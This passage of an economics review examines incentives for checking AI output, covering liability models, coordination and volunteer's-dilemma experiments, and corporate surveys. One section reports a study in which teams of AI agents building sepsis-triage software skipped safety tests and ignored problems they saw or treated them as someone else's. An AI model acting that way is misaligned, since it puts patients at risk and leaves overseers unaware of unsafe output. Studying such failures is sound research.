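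In the model, one reseller's effort does not depend on another's, even if they use the same foundation model, because a false answer harms only the reseller that sold it. If customers who received a false answer from one reseller stopped using all of them, the resellers' efforts would be complements, as in the airline model. Each reseller would gain less from its own effort when another's false answers were likely to drive its customers away anyway.

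*AI as a Credence Good* (2026) describes a "quality trap" that also arises because some customers can't judge quality. Two AI providers each choose whether to offer a low- or high-quality model, and only some users understand a certificate of quality. In the trap, both offer low quality even though society would be better off if one offered high quality. This is the only equilibrium under the conditions that produce the trap, so neither firm is waiting for the other to move first. The firms are also providers of AI rather than deployers.

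### A provider and a single user

Some models have only one deployer, so no coordination problem among deployers can arise. In these models, a cheap check can still go undone for other reasons.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an AI developer and an expert such as a doctor. The developer decides how much to invest in accuracy, but the expert cannot see how much was invested. The expert receives the AI's recommendation, may spend resources to verify it, and then chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one.

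In one of their numerical examples, the risky treatment is worth 4 to the expert. It has a 30% chance of being the wrong choice, which would harm the patient by 20 and the expert's reputation by 4. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations, which in this model are recommendations based on false information and no better than a coin toss. If the expert has to compensate the patient, their formulas imply that the expert checks a favourable recommendation whenever between 14% and 89% of recommendations are sound. The expert would ignore a less accurate system and rely on a more accurate one without checking.

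If the developer has to compensate the patient, the expert in this example never checks. When half of the recommendations are sound, a check would be worth about 1.07, more than five times its cost. The expert skips it because most of the benefit goes to the developer, who would otherwise pay for the harm.

De Chiara and colleagues also find cases of too much checking. When an expert's reputation is at greater risk, making the developer liable can lead the expert to use a very inaccurate AI system and check its output. With a system that inaccurate, a liable expert would just choose the safe treatment. Experts may also check too much if the developer is liable only when the expert has checked, because some then check mainly to protect themselves.

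When the expert is liable, the expert checks the right amount, but the developer has no reason to improve accuracy because the expert can't see the improvement and won't pay for it. If the expert could see it, both would make efficient choices. In Tsoy's model, where firms know how much training the provider has done before they negotiate fees, dividing an existing liability differently changes only the fees.

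The expert's checking can also reduce the developer's effort to make the model accurate. If the developer is liable and the expert's check catches 80% of hallucinations, the developer's gain from greater accuracy falls to a fifth of what it would be without the check. The expert's expectations can then prove correct in either of two outcomes: the developer makes the model highly accurate and the expert doesn't check it, or the developer makes it less accurate and the expert does. De Chiara and colleagues assume that the developer picks the more profitable of the two.

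*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a generalist that builds an AI model and a specialist that adapts it. Suppose the two share the revenue equally, the revenue equals the final level of safety, and each one's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table shows the results under different minimum safety standards.

| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
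|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Final product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 and final product 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A weak rule for the specialist alone makes the product slightly less safe. Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the generalist does. With the rule, the specialist has to make up for anything the generalist leaves out, so the generalist can stop investing and still collect half the revenue. Tsoy's model does not have this effect. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model having a simpler cost function and no explicit competition or bargaining.

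Both firms earn more under the stricter pair of rules than without any rule. They couldn't reach that outcome by promise alone, because once the generalist had added 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding another 0.5. Laufer and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma. The equilibrium without rules is Pareto-dominated, but the firms have no better equilibrium to move to.

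### Models with more than one equilibrium

Searches of recent preprints found no 2026 model that explicitly treats deployers' checks as complements, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest models found are about choices other than checking.

In *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026), one platform decides how much developers can take with them to another platform, and the other decides how much of that to recognise. Each step has a fixed cost and earns nothing unless the other platform also acts, so both may do nothing. This has the same structure as the collision story with a solo benefit of zero. *The partial adoption trap* (2026) finds two stable equilibria among doctors who adopt health AI, one where all adopt it fully and one where all adopt it only in part. Unlike these two papers, *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) deals with verification, but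 by individual users, whose habit of relying on AI without checking collectively creates a prisoner's dilemma.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, finds several equilibria in how courts treat promises about AI-assisted work. A firm that sells such work can promise to pay a multiple of the client's loss if the work fails. A large enough promise is credible evidence that the firm has people who can step in when the AI is wrong. Bauer assumes that courts enforce payments above ordinary compensation only if they see this human backup as worth protecting, and that they see it that way only in markets where large promises already work. Ordinary compensation is therefore always an equilibrium, and under some conditions there is a second with larger promises.

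Sharing a foundation model makes the second equilibrium harder to reach. If a client can prove 80% of failures, the promised payment must be at least 1.25 times the loss to compensate the client on average. If the AI checking the work shares a foundation model with the AI that produced it, both may miss the same errors. If that halves the share of failures the client can prove, the payment must be at least 2.5 times the loss. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, knows of no court that has recognised human backup as an interest of this kind.

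*Misinformation in Social Media* (Cisternas and Vásquez, 2022) gives the clearest example of checks as complements. It models social media users who can share a story unchecked, check it first, or not share it. Suppose a user gains 10 by sharing a true story, loses 20 by sharing a false one, and loses 4 by checking.

| Share of stories that are false | Payoff from checking first | Payoff from sharing unchecked | Best choice |
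|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −1 | −11 | Don't share |
| 50% | 1 | −5 | Check |
| 10% | 5 | 7 | Share unchecked |

Other users' checks keep false stories from spreading. When most stories are false, this gives a user a reason to start checking, because a check is more likely to find something worth sharing, so checks are complements. When few stories are false, more checking by others gives the user a reason to stop, so checks are substitutes. For some rates of fake-news production, Cisternas and Vásquez find three possible levels of checking: high, intermediate and none.

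A similar pattern could arise among deployers that pass AI-written documents to one another. If most of the accident reports Alder received were wrong, it would ignore them. If its rivals checked enough of the reports they sent, the reports might become worth checking, and if the rivals checked nearly all of them, Alder could rely on them without checking. If Alder could not ignore reports and had to act on every one, better reports could only reduce its need to check.

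### Why the results differ

| Model | Who chooses what | Equilibria | Too little or too much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoy | A provider and competing firms choose safety training | One | Firms do too much for joint profit; the provider may do too little |
| Catalini and colleagues | Deployers choose how much work to verify | One | Too little, because others bear part of the harm |
| Iyidogan and Ozkes | Resellers choose hidden verification | One | Less than if customers could see it |
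| De Chiara and colleagues | A developer chooses accuracy; an expert decides whether to check | One, once the developer has chosen between possible outcomes | Either, depending on who is liable |
| Laufer and colleagues | A generalist and then a specialist choose safety | One | Too little for both |
| Bauer | Courts and firms settle how large a promise is enforceable | One or more | Human backup may go unproven |
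| Cisternas and Vásquez | Social media users decide whether to check stories | Up to three levels of checking | Too little whenever anyone checks |

Whether firms do too little or too much depends on who gains or loses from their effort. In Tsoy's model, a firm's training hurts its rivals, so all the firms would gain from an agreement to train less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, each firm's effort raises revenue that both share, so both would gain from an agreement to do more. Either agreement would have to be enforceable. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the deployers wouldn't want even an enforceable agreement if the public bears the harm that they don't.

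The number of equilibria depends on whether one party's effort changes how much another gains from its own effort. Tsoy's approximation removes this effect between competing firms. The other supply-chain models either have only one deployer or assume that deployers don't affect one another's returns. Each of these models has a single equilibrium, but this is weak evidence that deployers face no coordination problem, because the models' assumptions rule one out.

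## Laboratory experiments on coordination and protection

Economists have paid people to play games with several equilibria in the laboratory, to see whether they get stuck in a bad one.

### Large groups and pairs

The best-known experiment comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Seven groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds of a weakest-link game. In each round, everyone chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own. Each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A person who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

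*A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) reports that by the tenth round the lowest effort was 1 in all seven groups, and 72% of participants chose 1. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of such experiments, lists several laboratories that got the same result with groups of 6 to 14. Van Huyck and colleagues also removed the cost of effort for a few rounds in some groups, and almost everyone soon chose 7, the highest effort. Once the cost returned, those groups fell back to low effort.

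Two people who played together repeatedly reached the best outcome, but people who met a new partner each round did not reliably do so. In a later experiment, groups of nine earned money according to their median effort, which one careless person can't drag down. These groups mostly stayed at the median of their first round. Devetag and Ortmann warn against comparing the two experiments directly, because straying from the group also carried a heavier penalty in the later game. They conclude from the whole literature that coordination failure is probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it.

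### Cheap and costly effort

Effort was expensive in the 1990 experiment, where each extra unit cost 10 cents and could earn at most 20. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, tested whether a lower cost helps. Their participants chose an effort between 110 and 170, and each earned, in cents, the lowest effort in the group minus a fraction c of their own. In the main sessions, ten students played ten rounds in pairs, with a new random partner each round.

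Participants tried harder when effort cost less. The set of equilibria doesn't explain this, because as long as c is between 0 and 1, any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it.

| Game | Cost of effort (c) | Average effort in the last three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, lowest effort counts | 1/4 | 159 |
| Pairs, lowest effort counts | 3/4 | 126 |
| Threes, lowest effort counts | 1/10 | 170 |
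| Threes, lowest effort counts | 1/2 | about 129 |
| Threes, median effort counts | 0.1 | 157 |
| Threes, median effort counts | 0.4 | 136 and 138 (two sessions) |
| Threes, median effort counts | 0.6 | 113 |

In the last three rounds of the low-cost sessions with pairs, every choice was above 140, the middle of the range, while almost every choice in the high-cost sessions was below it.

The experiments with groups of two and three, where the lowest effort determined the benefit, bear directly on checks that cost little. Raising effort alone brought no benefit, so the low-effort equilibrium existed at any positive cost of effort. People still moved away from it when effort cost little. Goeree and Holt explain this by the cost of mistakes. When a unit of effort costs a quarter of a cent (c = 1/4), a person who tries too hard wastes a quarter of a cent per unit, while a person who tries too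 little loses three quarters of a cent.

They generalise the idea to larger groups with a rule that favours the highest effort if c times the number of players is below 1, and the lowest if it is above 1. The equal-probability rule from global games gave the same threshold for the insurers' joint register. In the 1990 experiment, c times the number of players was about seven, which helps to explain why the groups' effort collapsed so completely.

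Cost had no statistically detectable effect on first-round choices, and choices at the two costs differed clearly only by the fifth round. A firm that decides once whether to test a new tool has no such practice rounds. But Goeree and Holt, in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, find that changes in payoffs can move behaviour far from the equilibrium prediction even in games people play only once.

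### Protection against a shared risk

Shafran (2010), in *Interdependent security experiments*, tested a game much closer to the airline model. Groups of seven students at the University of Colorado played fifteen rounds. Each player received 30 cents per round, could lose 24 cents of it, and could pay 4 cents for protection. Protection lowered a player's risk of loss from 40% to 38% if nobody else in the group bought it, and from 28% to 8% if everybody else did. A player who bought it alone therefore saved about half a cent on average, an eighth of the cost, and protection paid for itself only if at least five of the other six players also bought it. Nobody buying and everybody buying were both equilibria, but each player was on average nearly 4 cents a round better off when everybody bought.

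One variation halved the price for everyone. Another kept the price at 4 cents but gave two of the seven players free protection, leaving five to choose. The table also shows the average saving from protection if every possible number of other buyers is equally likely, and the share of choices that favoured protection, derived from Shafran's results.

| Version | Price | Other buyers needed before it pays | Average saving | Share who bought |
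|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 4 cents | 5 of 6 | 2.6 cents | 37% |
| Half price for all | 2 cents | 3 of 6 | 2.6 cents | 63% |
| Two players protected free | 4 cents | 3 of 4 | 3.4 cents | 43% |

Under the equal-probability rule, players should buy protection only in the half-price version, which was also the only version in which most people did. But the groups did not settle in either equilibrium. All players made the same choice in only about 3% of rounds across the three versions. In the rest, some bought protection and others didn't, so the buyers got little benefit from it.

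Part of the reason is that chance made it hard for players to see the value of protection. Players who had skipped it and then suffered a loss were 9 percentage points more likely to buy it in the next round. But players were no more likely to buy it after a round in which buying would have been the best reply to the others. Shafran then made both options free while keeping the expected payoffs the same, and groups reached an equilibrium in 10 of 100 rounds. When they went back to the original game, they reached one in only 4 of 100. Firms that learn about checking mainly from their own accidents may be just as slow to settle on a common practice.

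Giving two players free protection was a small test of whether a few firms' checks can tip the rest into checking. It raised buying among the other five players by only 6 to 9 percentage points, which may have been due to chance. This is roughly what the theory predicts. Two players were too few to form a critical coalition, because each of the other five still needed three of the remaining four to buy before protection was worth buying.

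*Coordination of strategic responses to security threats* (Hess, Holt and Smith, 2007) also found widespread coordination failure when players chose simultaneously. Groups did better when players could decide for themselves who moved first, presumably because later players could see that someone had already invested. They also did better when each player's own investment would stop the largest single threat to that player, which amounts to a larger benefit from investing alone. An earlier protection experiment by Kunreuther and three co-authors is less relevant here because, as Shafran notes, its games had only one equilibrium.

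Talking can work even better. Devetag and Ortmann describe a two-player stag hunt with a safe choice worth 800 points and a risky one worth 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. Players often failed to coordinate when neither or only one of them could send a message, but these failures disappeared when both could. This game was a favourable case for talk because a player who made the safe choice gained nothing extra if the other took the risk. In Hess and colleagues' game, such a player would gain, so promises are less believable.

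### When one volunteer is enough

The volunteer's dilemma predicts that people in larger groups are less likely to volunteer, and that larger groups are slightly more likely to end up with no volunteer. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested both predictions with groups of 2 to 12 people over 20 rounds. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted. But larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often, contrary to the theory.

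In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) ran a version with much larger groups in Amsterdam and Valencia, where 648 people each made a single decision. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. The predictions in the table come from the equilibrium in which all members volunteer with the same probability.

| Group size | Cost | Share who volunteered | Predicted share | Groups with a volunteer | Predicted chance of a volunteer |
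|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €5 | 31% | 29% | 67% | 65% |
| 3 | €8 | 20% | 11% | 41% | 28% |
| 15 | €5 | 20% | 5% | 6 of 6 | 52% |
| 15 | €8 | 11% | 2% | 6 of 6 | 21% |
| 39 | €5 | 23% | 2% | 1 of 1 | 51% |
| 39 | €8 | 23% | 0.6% | 1 of 1 | 20% |
| 103 | €5 | 21% | 0.7% | 1 of 1 | 50% |
| 92 | €8 | 18% | 0.2% | 1 of 1 | 20% |

The largest groups each played only once, so their success rates are weak evidence by themselves, but the individual volunteering rates are based on dozens of separate decisions. Goeree and colleagues explain the pattern by adding random variation to people's choices. If everyone has some chance of volunteering for reasons outside the theory, a large group will almost always include a volunteer. *Procedurally Rational Volunteers* also argues that the prediction that larger groups will fail lacks empirical support.

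With fifty firms and a check that costs 5% of the loss it prevents, the theoretical chance that nobody checks is below 5%. The experiments suggest it could be even lower, even though volunteering in Kopányi-Peuker's study cost at least half of the benefit. But the waste was larger than predicted. In the group of 103, about 22 people each paid €5 for something that one person could have supplied alone.

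Free-riding may also show up as delay. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment in which one member of each group of three had to invest for the whole group within two minutes. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but in two thirds of those the volunteer waited until the last moment. Deployers that all know of a fault could similarly wait months for somebody else to report it.

### Getting out of a bad equilibrium

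Brandts and Cooper tested whether groups that had already failed could recover. They put students in Barcelona and Cleveland into "firms" of four employees, who stayed together for thirty rounds. In each round, an employee chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Each hour of hard work cost the employee 5 units of pay, and everyone earned a bonus for each hour chosen by the member who chose the fewest.

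For the first ten rounds the bonus was 6 units per hour. An employee who moved from 0 to 10 hours risked losing 50 units to gain 10, which was worthwhile only if the chance that all three colleagues would do the same was at least five in six. After ten rounds, 45 of the 58 firms had at least one employee who did no hard work.

The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in most firms. At 14, the required chance falls to about 36%, though the working paper prints five in eleven. Ten rounds later, all four employees were working the full 40 hours in 15 of the 38 failing firms that got a higher bonus. In 11 of the 38, at least one employee still worked zero hours. Firms whose bonus stayed at 6 did not improve on average.

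Larger bonus increases didn't work better. With a bonus of 14, 7 of 24 failing firms reached full effort, while 8 of 14 did with a bonus of 8 or 10. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the increase worked mainly as a signal for everyone to raise effort together. Recovery depended on how many employees responded strongly at once. Those employees could lead the others to raise their effort, or give up when nobody followed. Firms that had spent twenty rounds at the low bonus instead of ten recovered somewhat less well.

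In ten firms the bonus later went back from 14 to 6. Eight of them were above zero effort by then. Four of those eight kept or regained their level, and the other four slipped. A temporary reward can therefore have lasting effects, as it could in the airline model, but it did not always have them here. It never had them in the 1990 experiment, where groups were much larger and people couldn't see who had tried.

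These small firms also did better than the rule about cost and group size predicts. With four employees, the score is 3.3 at a bonus of 6 and 1.4 at a bonus of 14, so the rule predicts zero effort at both. They probably did better because the same four people kept meeting, so an employee could work hard for a few rounds to encourage the rest.

### What firms can see

Employees in this experiment saw a list of everyone's hours after each round. In a companion study, Brandts and Cooper showed employees only the lowest number. Firms in that study were about as likely to fail initially, but much less likely to recover when the bonus rose. Alder is worse off than those employees because it usually sees neither how much Birch tests nor the lowest level of testing in the trade. If an insurer started testing to set an example, it would have to say so publicly before others could follow.

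The participants also knew exactly what each combination of choices would pay. A deployer has to guess how often the model fails, what a failure costs and how many failures a test would catch. If it underestimates these figures, it may skip a check that would save more than it costs, for reasons unrelated to its rivals' behaviour. The experiments can't detect this mistake because their instructions state the payoffs.

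Nearly all the participants were students playing for small amounts, such as an average of $9.07 for half an hour in Shafran's study. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. Firms have more at stake and more time to think, and they can talk to each other through a trade association. But a manager usually has to justify the expense of volunteering, while a student can volunteer on a whim, so the surplus of volunteers in large groups is the result least likely to carry over to firms.

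### When AI models make the choice

Firms could also let the same AI model decide what to check, and their decisions may then be alike even without strategic reasoning. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 language models with human participants on open questions, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. A second group earned a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and a third group for giving a different one.

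| Reward for | Pairs of people who gave the same answer | Pairs of copies of one model that did |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 31% | 72% |
| Differing | 4% | 27% |

The models responded to the incentives and often described the right strategy in their written reasoning, but they had difficulty avoiding one another. Pairs of different models agreed less often than copies of the same model, though the overall pattern was the same. It also held when the experimenters made the models' output more random.

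No option in the matching game costs more or is safer than the others, so the game doesn't show whether models would pay for a check that works only if others pay too. The result for differing answers is more informative. Fifty copies of one model in the volunteer's dilemma might all decide to check, or all decide that someone else will. Firms that wanted to test different parts of a shared model might likewise all pick the same part.

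Searches found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which several people or firms shared the job of checking AI output. The nearest evidence is about teams of AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either a single agent or a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers, to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a safety goal of catching nearly all cases and an incompatible cost goal. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two.

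Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the finished system was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem they saw or treat it as somebody else's. Having them review one another's work didn't reliably help, nor did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down what safety required.

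This resembles free-riding, but the agents had a common goal and no separate profits. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to agents keeping to their assigned tasks, which is often what their users want. People may face a similar problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applied a planning template for human oversight to an AI hiring system and found that two officially appointed overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other.

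## Workers' checks, firms' checks and what surveys show

The games in the earlier sections model firms' decisions, but most survey figures on checking describe what workers do with a tool they already have. A worker who skips a check has different reasons from a firm that runs no tests.

### A firm's test and a worker's effort

Suppose Alder handles 50,000 claims a year. Its €10,000 test before launch then costs 20 cents a claim, and less if the business grows. A handler who opens the original file to look up a date spends about ten minutes, which at €30 an hour costs €5 a claim, however many claims there are. Alder can also measure an error rate over thousands of files, while a handler who sees a wrong date once in a hundred claims may take it for a one-off. Alder pays when it wrongly refuses a claim, signs the contract with the provider, and loses business if its quotes arrive after Birch's.

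Checking takes the handler effort, and the handler may never hear what became of the claim. Colleagues' habits and the employer's rewards probably matter more to the handler than anything Birch does. Handlers can also have their own coordination failure. If Alder pays a bonus to handlers who keep up with the team's average pace, a handler who is the only one checking loses the bonus, but nobody loses it if the whole team slows down together. Alder can solve that problem by changing the bonus, but Alder, Birch and Cedar have no common boss who could change their incentives.

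### When a worker hands the task to AI

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who makes two choices: the probability d of handing a task to the AI, and the effort s that goes into checking the result. Both lie between 0 and 1. If the AI does a task correctly with probability a and the worker does so with probability w, the task succeeds with probability

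p = (1 − d)w + d[a + (1 − a)φ(s)w].

Here φ(s) is the chance that checking with effort s uncovers an AI error. A worker who finds one redoes the task by hand. The worker's payoff is

bp − ℓ(1 − p) − cost,

where b is the gain from a success, ℓ is the loss from a failure, and the cost covers doing, checking and redoing tasks. The employer's payoff has the same form, but the employer has more to gain and lose, and counts only part of the worker's effort as a cost. The worker chooses d and s, and the employer has to live with the result.

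In the paper's main example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, and a failure is worth -6 and -12. The employer counts 30% of the worker's effort. The table applies the paper's formulas to five workers, who differ in how much effort the task takes them by hand and how well they find AI errors. Payoffs without AI are in brackets.

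| Effort by hand | Checking ability | Worker's choice | AI errors caught | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | Works by hand | – | 3.50 (3.50) | 7.20 (7.20) |
| 1 | 0.36 | Uses AI and checks | 35% | 3.52 (3.50) | 7.05 (7.20) |
| 1 | 0.50 | Uses AI and checks | 45% | 3.78 (3.50) | 7.69 (7.20) |
| 2 | 0.10 | Uses AI, no checks | 0% | 3.10 (2.50) | 4.90 (6.90) |
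| 2 | 0.50 | Uses AI and checks | 42% | 3.63 (2.50) | 7.46 (6.90) |

The first two workers are almost identical, but one does every task by hand and the other gives every task to the AI. This happens because the payoff is linear in d. If handing over one task is worth slightly more than doing it by hand, the same is true of every other task, so the worker hands over everything or nothing. The second worker gains 0.02 from switching to the AI, and the employer loses 0.15.

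The jump comes where a worker starts using AI. In this example, checking effort rises gradually with ability among workers who already delegate everything. Workers for whom the task takes an effort of 2 start to check at an ability of about 0.17, and those just above that level check very little. Huang and colleagues also show that the jump becomes a gradual change if each further task is harder to hand over than the last.

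A better AI model can make the employer worse off. Suppose a worker can't find AI errors and the task takes them an effort of 1.2. If the AI is right 65% of the time, the worker does the task by hand. At 67%, the worker delegates everything, and the employer's payoff falls from 7.14 to 5.42. If many firms use the same model, one update could cause this change at all of them in the same week, even if no worker or firm copies another.

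Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the model's quantities from records of clinicians who made diagnoses with and without AI. In their example, one clinician matched the experts' labels in 17 of 38 cases alone and in 15 with the AI. The AI alone matched them in 14. The clinician took a third less time with the AI and, by the model's formula, caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The two-case difference between the clinician's results with and without the AI could easily be due to chance, and the paper presents the example as an illustration rather than a test.

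In this model, a worker's choice doesn't depend on what other workers or other firms do, so unchecked AI output can become common without anyone being stuck in a bad equilibrium.

### Paying for scrutiny

An employer who wants workers to check AI output has to reward them for doing so. In *The Verification Shift* (2026), from the Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, Matthias Fahn and Jie Gong argue that AI moves much professional work from producing drafts to judging them, and that reviewers paid mainly for speed will tend to "rubber-stamp output". They want firms to hold reviewers accountable for errors that surface later, and to assign experienced people to the outputs where a mistake would do the most harm. The piece is a one-page opinion without data, from a lab that carries a consulting firm's name.

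Accountability for errors is hard to arrange when errors are rare. Suppose Alder tells its handlers to look up every date but pays them €2 for each claim they close. A handler can close 20 claims a day with the checks and 30 without, so skipping them earns €20. One summary in a hundred has a wrong date, and Alder re-examines 5% of files. It would then find one missed error per handler about every 67 working days, and would have to deduct more than €1,333 each time to make skipping unprofitable. If its software recorded whether the handler had opened the original file, the same sample would turn up three skipped checks every two days, and a deduction of €14 each would be enough. (A handler can of course open a file without reading it.)

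Huang and colleagues also consider rewarding workers for checks that the employer can observe, and find that the effect depends on the worker's ability. In the table, the worker with an ability of 0.10 would start checking if the employer paid half the cost of the effort, but would catch only 8% of the AI's errors. The employer's payoff would rise only from 4.90 to 5.09. Training that worker, or having them do the task by hand again, would help the employer more.

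### What the surveys asked

In McKinsey's *The state of AI*, published in March 2025, 27% of respondents whose organisations use generative AI said employees review all of its output before use. A similar share said employees review 20% or less. The survey's 1,491 respondents, in 101 countries, answered in July 2024, so the results are weak evidence of current practice. Respondents in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than others to say employees review everything.

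Larger organisations were more likely to be managing cybersecurity and privacy risks, but no more likely to be working on accuracy. That is a little surprising, because a large firm can spread the cost of a test over more output.

In May and June 2026, McKinsey instead asked 1,719 people whether their organisations had determined how and when the output of AI models needs human validation (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). A firm could truthfully answer yes after deciding that most output needs no validation. McKinsey also sells advice on AI, and treats this practice as one of the habits of companies that profit from AI.

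Ethisphere, a company that sells benchmarks of ethics and compliance programmes, surveyed 134 organisations in June and July 2026. It found that 85% had a written AI policy, and most expected a human to review AI output before anyone used it. Only 32% monitored or audited how staff used the tools, and 15% required staff to document AI-assisted work. Organisations that did neither would have trouble finding out whether the reviews took place.

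Firms also override their own rules. EY, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI governance, found that 47% of AI decision-makers know their organisation bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster (reported in Gonzalez, 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*). This figure is closer to the firm's decision in the earlier games than any figure on staff reviews. These organisations may have hurried because of rivals, as in the example of the insurers' quotes, or because of an executive's own deadline.

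Finance seems to have the opposite pattern, with many people checking at firms that have no policy. In *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, Randall (2026) describes a survey that Macabacus, which sells software for finance teams, sent to its own 75,000 users, but doesn't say how many answered. Among those who did, 85% spend at least half an hour checking AI-generated models and other content before it goes to a client. Yet 36% of those who use AI daily or weekly work at firms with no guardrails.

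The article's headline overstates the survey's findings. In the survey, 62% of respondents said they believe an AI error reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Of these, 46% chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed", so only about a third of all respondents had more than a suspicion. A quarter wanted automated checks inside the tools they already use, a finding that serves the commercial interests of a company that makes such tools.

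*Compliance teams risk fines when skipping AI checks* (Catugal, 2026) reports a survey by the firm Enhesa of 273 senior decision-makers at companies with at least 5,000 employees. The survey found that 40% of compliance teams frequently or always follow an AI's advice about regulations without asking an expert to check it. Of the teams that skipped review entirely, 37% reported a regulatory fine, compared with 13% of the others. *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it* (Wright, 2026) had given the 40% figure in October. *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, 2026), published in *Compliance Week* in November, reports that teams that skip checks are nearly three times as likely to report a fine. All three articles probably describe the same survey, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

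Enhesa sells AI tools for compliance and advertises the quality of the data behind them, so it benefits if readers distrust ordinary AI output. The question itself may also produce part of the gap, because Catugal lists the fines among the consequences of "unverified or incorrect AI output", and a team that reviews everything cannot attribute a fine to unverified output. Teams that skip reviews may also be short of staff, and might be fined more often for that reason alone.

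If the reviews caused the whole gap, that would be evidence against a coordination failure. Review would lower the chance of a fine by 24 percentage points even in an industry where many teams skip it, so a single firm would benefit from reviewing whenever a fine costs more than about four times as much as the review.

Some firms leave the checking of AI output to another AI, according to *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026), which reports research on UK business leaders by GWI, a seller of market research data. GWI found that 56% had relied on AI for a major decision and later learned that its output was false or misleading. Woollacott calls the 26% who reported financial losses "more than half", so it isn't clear which group that share refers to. Whether a second AI is an independent check depends on how often the two make the same mistake. A manager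 who relies on a second AI may well tell a survey that the firm checks its output.

### The same rate from five causes

Suppose a survey finds that 27 of 100 firms check a shared AI model, close to the share McKinsey reported. A check costs the first firm €1,000, the second €2,000, and so on up to €100,000 for the last. The table gives five situations that all lead to this result, with amounts in thousands of euros.

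| Situation | What a check is worth to a firm | Who would gain from more checks | What other firms do if a regulator makes 25 more firms check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes are low | 27.5 | Nobody | Nothing changes |
| Customers bear most of the harm | 27.5, and another 53 to customers | Customers | Nothing changes |
| Staff ignore the policy | 80.5, but staff carry out the policy at only 27 of the 80 firms that have one | Each firm's owners | Nothing changes |
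| Free-riding | 54.5 if no other firm checks, and 1 less for each one that does | The firms as a group | 12 of the original 27 stop |
| Coordination failure | 27.5 if fewer than half of the others check, otherwise 80.5 | The firms as a group | At least 28 of the remaining 48 start |

When the stakes are low, 27 is the right number of firms to be checking, since each of the other 73 would spend more on a check than it saves. When staff ignore the policy, a firm can solve the problem without its rivals' help. The firms have a second equilibrium only in the last row, and in it 80 of them check and none wants to stop. The survey result is 27 in every row, and a larger or more careful survey would not change it.

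The situations differ in the last column, which shows how firms respond when other firms change their behaviour. A one-time survey doesn't record that. Several causes probably operate together. Some firms may have little at stake while others have a policy that their staff ignore, and a survey combines all their answers into one percentage.

### Imitation or common circumstances

A researcher could also look at whether firms check more when their competitors do. That pattern would fit strategic complements, but it would also appear if all the firms in a trade faced the same risks, rules and AI model. The economist Charles Manski named this difficulty the reflection problem in 1993. Someone who sees a person and their reflection move together can't tell which is causing the movement without knowing how mirrors work.

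Suppose home insurers check for eight hours a week on average and travel insurers for four. Imitation could explain the difference. If the stakes are 4 for home insurers and 2 for travel insurers, and each firm checks for a number of hours equal to its own stakes plus half its trade's average hours, the averages come out at eight and four. The averages would be the same if firms ignored one another and checked for two hours per unit of stakes. A change over time may not distinguish the two explanations either. If a court ruling raised every firm's stakes by 1, average checking in each trade would rise by two hours under both.

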